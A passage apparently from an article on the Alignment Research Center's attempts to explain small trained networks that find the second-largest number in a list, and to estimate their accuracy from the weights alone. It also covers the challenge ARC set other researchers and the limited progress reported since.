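With only two numbers, x₀ and x₁, the second largest is the smaller one. The 10-parameter network scores each position and picks the one with the higher score. The difference between the scores is a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where the positive coefficients a₀ and a₁ depend on which of six regions the pair of numbers falls in. In four regions, the network answers correctly if the correct coefficient is larger. In the other two, the coefficients should be equal, and they agree to within about one part in 2¹¹. ARC deduces from this an error rate of about 1 in 2π × 2¹¹, or 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate. Sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to be as accurate.

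The explanation has about 40 bits of surprise. Of these, 14 come from checking the signs and sizes of the weights, 4 from comparing the coefficients in the first four regions, and 11 from each of the two near-equalities. ARC thinks this total plausibly matches the amount of selection in training. But the number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the list, so checking them one by one soon becomes infeasible. For the 32-parameter network, ARC reduced the number of checks by using approximate symmetries in the weights.

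The 432-parameter network has 16 hidden neurons, and ARC worked out roughly what five of them do. One holds the largest number so far, ignoring the latest, and another holds how much the latest number raised that maximum. Others compare the latest number with the maximum of a list that leaves out one earlier position. Using this idea, ARC built a network by hand, with 22 hidden neurons, that is 99 per cent accurate. But most of the other 11 neurons in the trained network have many strong connections, and ARC couldn't match them to neurons in the handmade one. It also had no way to account for the errors in its approximations, so it couldn't use this partial understanding to estimate the trained network's accuracy adequately.

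ARC has challenged other researchers to estimate this network's accuracy as efficiently as sampling does. One close estimate could be luck, so the method has to do well on average over networks trained from different random starts. A test that takes less computation is to add noise to one network's weights and estimate the accuracy of each noisy copy. The noise has to change the accuracy significantly, or a constant guess would score well. For example, if the accuracies averaged 95 per cent and typically differed from this by one percentage point, always guessing 95 per cent would be as accurate as estimating each copy's accuracy from about 475 samples.

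Several commenters on ARC's post described more of the network's behaviour. Hilton asked one of them to turn the description into an estimate, which would mean deducing the correlations between neurons from the weights instead of observing them. In a later comment, he called the progress of the previous six months "fairly marginal" and wrote that the challenge was not much closer to being met. This assessment excluded ARC's research on other networks, which he thought might eventually help.
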